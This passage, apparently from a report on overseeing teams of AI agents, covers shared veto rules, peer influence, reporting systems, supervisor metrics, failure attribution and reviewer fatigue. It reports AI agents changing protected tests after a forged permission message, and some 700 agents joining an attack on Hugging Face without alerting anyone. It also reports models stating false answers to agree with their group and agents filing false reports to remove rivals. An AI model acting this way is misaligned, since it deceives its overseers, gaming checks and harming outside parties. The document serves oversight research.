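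The proof gives each point in the process a rank, which is roughly the number of avoidable bad choices that still separate it from harm. One choice can lower the rank by at most one, and there is always a choice that doesn't lower it. If the process starts at rank *k*, the designer can put a different agent in charge of each rank, so that each agent can refuse one step towards harm. Mohsen and Naumov also give a fast method for calculating the ranks. Sometimes no division of control works. For example, two-oversight is impossible with three factories and lakes in which two loads kill the fish.

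### Rogue agents

Mohsen and Naumov claim that two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and that (*k* + 1)-oversight protects against *k* colluding rogue agents. They give no proof, but the claim follows from the definitions if every other agent adopts a strategy that prevents the harm as soon as it has one, and keeps to it. If *k* + 1 agents are responsible for a harm and only *k* are rogue, at least one responsible agent is not rogue. That agent had a way to prevent the harm whatever the others did, and would have used it, so the harm can't happen.

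In the lake example, Red can't kill the fish in Lake A as long as Green sends one of its loads elsewhere. But Red and Green together can kill the fish, and Amber can't prevent it.

The invoicing firm could achieve three-oversight by letting a change go live only if the software agent submits it, the testing agent passes it and the reviewing agent approves it. Any one of these agents could then stop a faulty change from reaching customers, even if the other two were rogue.

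The logging detour is a different kind of harm, because peers with a veto can block bad work but can't ensure that anyone does the right work. Suppose the harm is that the rounding is still wrong this evening, and there is time for only one attempt. If the software agent spends the day on the logs, its peers can reject the work but can't fix the rounding. The software agent couldn't have guaranteed a fix either, because a peer might have rejected a correct one. Nobody is responsible by Mohsen and Naumov's definition.

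### When all three vote for the harm

Suppose instead that the three agents decide by secret majority vote whether to release a faulty change, and all three vote yes. If any one of them had voted no, the change would still have passed two to one. No agent had a strategy that would have prevented the release, so nobody is responsible.

Mohsen and Naumov discuss a similar vote on whether to kill a cat, and accept that most people would hold all three voters responsible. Their definitions cover only decisions that agents take in turn, but even when the agents vote in turn, none of them can prevent the killing alone. The first agent can't stop the other two from voting yes. If the second votes no, the third can still vote yes. By the time the third votes, the result is already settled.

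Other definitions of responsibility give different answers:

| An agent is responsible if it… | Secret vote | Vote in turn |
|---|---|---|
| could have prevented the harm whatever the others did | Nobody | Nobody |
| removed the last chance of avoiding the harm | Nobody | The second voter |
| did less than its best to avoid the harm | All three | Not defined |

The last definition agrees with how most people judge the secret vote, but it works only when every agent acts once and at the same time, so it is of little use for work that passes from one agent to the next.

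Changing the voting rule to require all three votes for a release is simpler and restores three-way oversight, but a single reviewer could then hold up all the work.

### Why an agent with a veto may not use it

*k*-oversight guarantees that *k* agents could have prevented a harm, but an agent with a veto still has to notice the fault and use the veto. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines whether an agent that steps in when it works alone still does so when it has teammates. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people since Darley and Latané's experiments on bystanders in 1968.

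*Aligning AI Teams* also describes earlier theoretical work by Naumov and Tao, who use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where several agents could each have prevented an outcome. Two-oversight requires this condition for every harmful outcome. Naumov has therefore co-written one paper that treats the condition as a safety net and another that treats it as a problem, which a team can avoid by giving a single agent authority over the outcome. *Aligning AI Teams* reaches a similar conclusion about authority.

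Both views can be right. Another agent with a veto may catch faults the others miss, but it can also make the others less careful. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80 per cent of faults. Three equally careful reviewers with independent errors would together catch 99.2 per cent. If each relies on the others and catches only 40 per cent, they would together catch 78.4 per cent, slightly less than the single reviewer. The team has three-oversight in both cases. Correlated errors would further reduce the benefit of extra reviewers.

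An agent may also notice a fault and not report it. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) claims that models sometimes work out the correct answer but state a false one to agree with the group. It distinguishes agents that adopt the group's wrong answer from agents that disengage from the task, because an accuracy score would count both as errors. The invoicing firm could reduce the pressure to agree by collecting each reviewer's verdict before showing that reviewer the other verdicts.

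### How peers' messages influence an agent

A peer's bad example could also tempt an agent to break a rule. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven software repairs. Each repair had a real bug and a test that no correct fix could pass. The instructions prohibited changing the tests, so an agent could not succeed within the rules. It could still keep working, stop, refuse, or ask a person for help.

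Every agent was told that the tests contradicted the task. Some agents also read that a peer had changed the protected test, and either that no penalty had followed or that the change had been blocked and reversed. Others read a forged message giving them permission to change it. Adding up Zhang's counts for all three models, under three combinations of instructions and tools, gives these totals:

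| Extra information | Runs | Agent asked a person for help | Agent changed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 19 (41%) | 0 |
| A peer changed the test without penalty | 53 | 29 (55%) | 0 |
| A peer changed the test and the change was reversed | 51 | 30 (59%) | 0 |
| Forged permission | 52 | 14 (27%) | 3 |

No agent followed the peer's example in 104 runs. However, in two of the three combinations, the instructions included a warning not to treat a peer's behaviour as permission. Only 30 runs lacked that warning, and zero cases in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent.

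Agents asked for help more often after reading about a peer's violation, but the difference could be due to chance, and the number of runs varied between models. All three rule violations followed the forged permission, so a team without a manager still needs a reliable way to tell whether a message really comes from someone with authority.

Zhang also put agents in teams of three that shared the code and a message board. The board began with only a welcome message, reading and posting were optional, and no agent could see another's private reasoning. Half of the 42 team runs used three copies of Sol, and the other half used one agent from each model.

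Typically, one agent posted a diagnosis that pointed to a particular line of code, and the others inspected it themselves before they agreed or changed course. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied did not check one another's claims this way, probably in part because each had private documents, while Zhang's agents could all open the same files. So peers at the invoicing firm will probably check one another more reliably if they can all read the code and the test results.

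The mixed teams identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for the Sol teams, though this gap could be due to chance. They also posted 15 messages telling other agents what not to do, compared with seven from the Sol teams. The mixed teams asked a person for help 23 times, and the Sol teams ten times. All ten of the Sol teams' requests came from a single run and were about a faulty editing tool, so no Sol team reported the impossible test to a person. In the mixed teams, Fable was the main source of both the warnings and the requests for help. Whether a team enforced a rule may therefore have depended on having one agent that tended to speak up.

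### When peers join in

A message board can spread bad ideas as easily as good ones. Bisconti and colleagues note that having few links between agents limits the spread of errors but also makes it harder for the group to correct them. Zhang describes a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which ways of exploiting the task spread through the shared infrastructure of large swarms of research agents, while other agents independently began to report the exploits and enforce norms.

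Agents don't always object. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint investigation for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

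So an agent may know that something is wrong and still not oppose its peers. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, the investigators' search found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting people to misconduct, but none of them did. As with the majority vote, one agent's refusal would not have stopped the others, though a warning to a person might have. The agents also shared an interest in the attack because they hoped it would help them cheat on their tasks. However many agents a firm uses, it can't count on them to restrain one another when they all stand to gain from the same violation.

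### Giving agents a way to report one another

A firm can give agents rules and a channel for reporting violations, instead of hoping that they will object. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using three simulated settings where agents competed: advertising on social media, running rival chatbots and fishing in a shared lake. They made half the agents in each group bad, either by training them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, or by prompting them to win at all costs. Some prompts also encouraged misuse of the reporting system.

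Under the simplest rule, the system removed any agent that another agent reported, and the bad agents used this to eliminate competitors. When the bad agents were specially trained, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the advertising and chatbot settings. In the fishing setting, those agents mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest they did so out of self-interest, because an agent that overfishes harms everyone else on the lake, whereas an advertiser gains when any rival is removed, honest or not.

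They then tried four better rules. The table shows each rule's lowest and highest scores across 12 tests, one for each combination of the three settings and four kinds of bad agent. A score of 1 means the rule was no better than chance at removing bad agents while sparing good ones.

| Rule | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every agent that another agent reports | 0.74 | 3.14 |
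| Have a language model check each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check each report, and remove the reporter if the report is false | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Give more weight to reporters with a good record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Do the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that filed many false reports, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake. The last rule never had the highest peak, but it was the most dependable. It gives each agent a reputation:

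reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *c* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

where *v* is the number of reports that proved valid, *f* is the number that proved false, and *c* sets how severe the penalty is. A new agent starts at 2/3. With *c* = 3, one false report lowers its reputation to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. The agent would need six valid reports to make up for one false report, and 18 to make up for two. The system checks an accusation only when the reputations of the agents making it add up to at least 2/3. It therefore checks a new agent's report immediately, but an agent with a false report on its record may need others to support it.

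The invoicing firm could use the same formula to deal with a reviewer that rejects everything, because each unfounded rejection would reduce the weight of the next. It would need a way to identify unfounded rejections, such as running the test the reviewer says will fail. False accusations should be less of a problem at the firm than in the simulations, because its agents aren't competing and it has no reason to expect half of them to be bad.

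These agents didn't govern themselves, though, because Ye and Steinhardt wrote the rules and provided the reporting channel, and a program outside the group decided which agents to remove. The invoicing firm would need something similar, because without the project-management agent, no agent on the team is allowed to pause the software agent. If the testing agent reported the logging detour after ten minutes, the software agent could carry on.

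## How can one tell whether a supervising agent is doing its job?

If the invoicing firm brings back its project-management agent, it won't be able to tell from the alarm log alone whether the agent is worth having. A month's log might contain 140 alarms, but that count doesn't show how many cut a detour short and how many interrupted good work. The log also has no record of the detours that the agent missed.

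### What to measure

A supervisor can do well on any single measure and still be useless, so the firm needs several.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | Faults flagged, divided by all faults | A supervisor that flags everything scores 100 per cent |
| False alarms | Good steps flagged, divided by all good steps | A supervisor that flags nothing scores zero |
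| Change in the final result | Tickets completed correctly with the supervisor, minus those completed without it | Something other than supervision may have caused the change |
| Time to detection | Steps or minutes from the start of a fault to the alarm | It leaves out faults that the supervisor never noticed |
| Cost | Money and waiting time, including rework after alarms | A cheap supervisor can cause expensive rework |
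| Load on people | Alarms per reviewer per day, and minutes spent on each | Minutes per alarm also fall when reviewers stop reading |

The final result used to judge a supervising agent has to include everything the firm cares about. For example, anyone who judged the chief executive agent in Anthropic's shop by discounts alone would have missed the rise in refunds.

False alarms are easy to underestimate. Imagine that the software agent takes 1,000 steps in a month and that 50 of them are off task. A supervisor that catches 90 per cent of those flags 45. If it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950 steps, it adds 95 false alarms. Only 45 of its 140 alarms are right, or 32 per cent. In general,

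share of alarms that are right = *b* × *c* / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of steps that are off task (the base rate), *c* the share of those that the supervisor catches, and *f* the share of good steps that it wrongly flags.

If the supervisor caught every off-task step, the share of its alarms that are correct would rise only from 32 to 34 per cent. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent would raise that share to 83 per cent. The share falls as the software agent improves. If the agent took 10 off-task steps instead of 50, the original supervisor would raise 108 alarms, and only 9 would be correct.

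The chance of a false alarm is also much higher per run than per step. If each good step has a 10 per cent chance of triggering an alarm, a faultless run of 20 steps has an 88 per cent chance of at least one interruption.

### A fair trial for the invoicing firm

The firm could take 100 finished tickets, restore the code to its state before each one, and run every ticket several times under four conditions.

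| Condition | What happens | What a better result with the supervisor would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | The software agent works alone | The agent would have completed the ticket anyway |
| Plain retry | The agent makes a second attempt from scratch, and its own tests decide which attempt to submit | The improvement came from having another try |
| Checklist | The agent must reproduce the faulty invoice, name the line at fault and test a credit note | A written procedure would have done as well |
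| Supervisor | The project-management agent watches and can step in | |

The comparison with a retry matters because any supervisor uses extra computing, which might help however the firm spends it. The AgentGUI audit had no such comparison. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) compares a program that looks for the critical error in an agent's run with asking the same model directly 40 times and taking a majority vote. The vote used slightly more tokens than the program but was right only 29.56 per cent of the time, so extra tokens alone did not explain the program's better score.

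The project-management agent should also run on the same model as the software agent. Otherwise the firm needs a fifth condition, in which the stronger model works on the tickets itself.

A separate program should score the finished work with tests that neither agent can read. If the project-management agent could see the tests, it could steer its colleague to pass them even if the invoices were wrong. A person who doesn't know which condition produced the work can judge whether it did only what the ticket asked. Even with 100 tickets, a rise from 80 successes to 86 could easily be luck, which is one reason to repeat the runs.

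In a separate batch of runs, the firm should plant faults at known steps, such as rounding code that fails on credit notes or a plan to rewrite the logging library, so that it knows what the supervisor should catch and when. It should also plant harmless surprises, such as a necessary edit to the shared number-formatting routine. Otherwise, a supervisor that objects to every edit outside the tax module would seem to perform very well.

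Planted faults also help measure what a supervisor misses, because random checks can fail to find rare errors. In the example with 1,000 steps, the supervisor left 860 unflagged, and only five of those were off task. A person who checked 100 of the 860 at random would have a slightly better than even chance of finding none of the five.

### Finding the step at which a run went wrong

When a run fails naturally, nobody knows in advance where it went wrong. Finding the agent and step responsible is called failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 184 failures from 127 agent teams. This took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels.

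The experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. On the resulting benchmark, Who&When, the best automated methods named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, in which a model has to find and classify every error in a run. Its 148 runs contain 841 errors, and the best model scored 11 per cent.

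Newer models do much better, but they still miss about half of the decisive steps. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports its best result for Claude Opus 5 with a map of how the agents influenced one another. It found the right step in 55.2 per cent of Who&When failures by automatically assembled teams, compared with 46.4 per cent when it read the whole log without the map. On failures by a hand-built team, the figures were 29.3 and 22.4 per cent. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 45 per cent of decisive steps, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also missed about half.

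Some of these failures are hard to explain because the logs are incomplete. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with full records. With these records, its method found the right agent 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Rerunning parts of the work to test suspected causes raised step accuracy to 33 per cent. The invoicing firm should therefore log the ticket, messages and files that each agent received, as well as its output.

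The two benchmarks also assign blame differently. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error in the credit-note case is the software agent's faulty rounding code. Chen and colleagues would blame a reviewing agent that approved the code, because its job was to catch such errors and the failure was avoidable until it gave approval. Their definition is more useful for judging a supervisor.

A high score may also depend on where errors tend to fall in a benchmark's runs. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes a trained model that found 82 per cent of errors in unfamiliar kinds of task but 49.0 per cent with unfamiliar agent frameworks, where always blaming the last step would have found 49.4 per cent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, never named the exact step on TRAIL's runs, while always guessing the middle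 step was right 10 per cent of the time on research questions and 3 per cent on software tasks.

*TRAJDEBUG* scores how well its program locates errors for two uses, investigating a failure and stopping one. An estimate that is a few steps off can still help an investigator, but a late one can't help stop the failure. The program placed the error within five steps in either direction 72.8 per cent of the time, and at the exact step or one of the three before it 50.2 per cent of the time.

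### AgentForesight

All of these methods examine a run that has already failed, but a supervisor has to judge an unfinished run that may well succeed. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this. After every step, the model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names the step and agent at fault. The model looks for a decisive error that has already happened, whereas the steering agent's trigger estimates how much depends on the next action.

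The data consist of 2,272 runs by agent teams working on programming, mathematics and research questions. Of these, 1,158 succeeded without an apparent error at any step, and 1,114 failed. The researchers created the programming failures by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. Most of the failed research runs went wrong without a planted error, and GPT-5.4 located the errors by proposing candidates and then checking them.

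The auditor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and was trained in two stages. In the first, it compared pairs of partial runs, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it, and learned to raise an alarm only for the run that contained the error. In the second, it earned more reward the closer its answer was to the step where the error occurred, and extra reward for naming the right agent.

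The table shows results on 332 runs that the auditor had not seen in training. The run counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Measure | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms in 163 failed runs | 125 | 142 | 144 |
| Alarms that named the exact step | 97 | 88 | 62 |
| False alarms in 169 successful runs | 4 | 73 | 145 |
| Average distance from the right step | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps | 2.67 steps |
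| Time per check | 1.0 seconds | 25.8 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised an alarm in more of the failed runs than AgentForesight did, but it also interrupted 43 per cent of the successful ones. About half of the test runs failed, which makes its alarms look more reliable than they would be in a business with fewer failures. If 100 of 1,000 tickets failed, at the same rates AgentForesight would raise 98 alarms, about 78 per cent of them on failing tickets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise 476, 18 per cent of them on failing tickets.

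The small auditor is also fast enough to check every step. It would add 41 seconds to a 40-step run when using a powerful graphics processor, compared with 17 minutes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

It is less clear how early AgentForesight detects a failure, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the delay before the alarm. The 0.59 steps are the distance between the step it blamed and the right one. An auditor that raised the alarm at step 12 and correctly blamed step 10 would have a distance of zero, despite the two-step delay.

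Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Zhang and colleagues score each supervisor out of 100, combining the share of errors it pinpointed with the share of its alarms that were exactly right. AgentForesight scored 78.9 on programming and 77.4 on mathematics, where most of the errors were planted. It scored 48.7 on the research questions, only seven points above DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

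AgentForesight also tested its auditor on Who&When failures. The auditor named the right step 57.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 38.1 per cent of the time. These percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42, so each model's score may cover only the runs in which it raised an alarm. If so, GPT-4.1 found about as many errors as the auditor, which did better mainly by raising fewer wrong alarms.

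Nobody acted on any of these alarms, so the trial can't show whether AgentForesight would improve the final result. One false alarm suggests how it might do harm. A checking agent wrongly rejected a correct answer to a maths problem, and AgentForesight raised the alarm before the agent reworked the problem and accepted the answer.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

The firm could have a third agent check the project-management agent, but the third agent would need checking too. Eventually a person has to deal with the alarms and approvals, and people become less careful as the number of alarms and approvals grows.

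In the example with 140 alarms, suppose a tired reviewer acts on only half of the 45 correct ones and stops about 22 off-task steps. A more selective supervisor might raise 50 alarms, of which 30 are correct. If the reviewer has time to read them properly and acts on 90 per cent of the correct ones, the reviewer stops 27 off-task steps. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also argues that referring more actions to a person can make a system less safe.

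The best measured evidence on approval by habit comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months. Each person had reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents. The average approval rate rose from 30.5 per cent in the first half of a reviewer's record to 36.6 per cent in the second. From the first tenth of the reviews to the last, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and written comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most.

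Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more generous. But the agents may have been writing better code, which would make it reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out.

Other people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files, so even an attentive user could have missed the danger.

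Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how much each reviewer handles in a given period. The firm would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent and undo its work, and should keep making some decisions themselves so they don't lose the skill.

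*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work or have targets for how much they review. At the invoicing firm, this would rule out a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of tickets closed.

The reviewers need testing as well. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The firm can also have someone examine real past cases with plenty of time, then compare that verdict with what reviewers decide under their normal load. The invoicing firm could occasionally submit a branch with the credit-note error for approval, as long as the server blocks the merge if the reviewer approves it.
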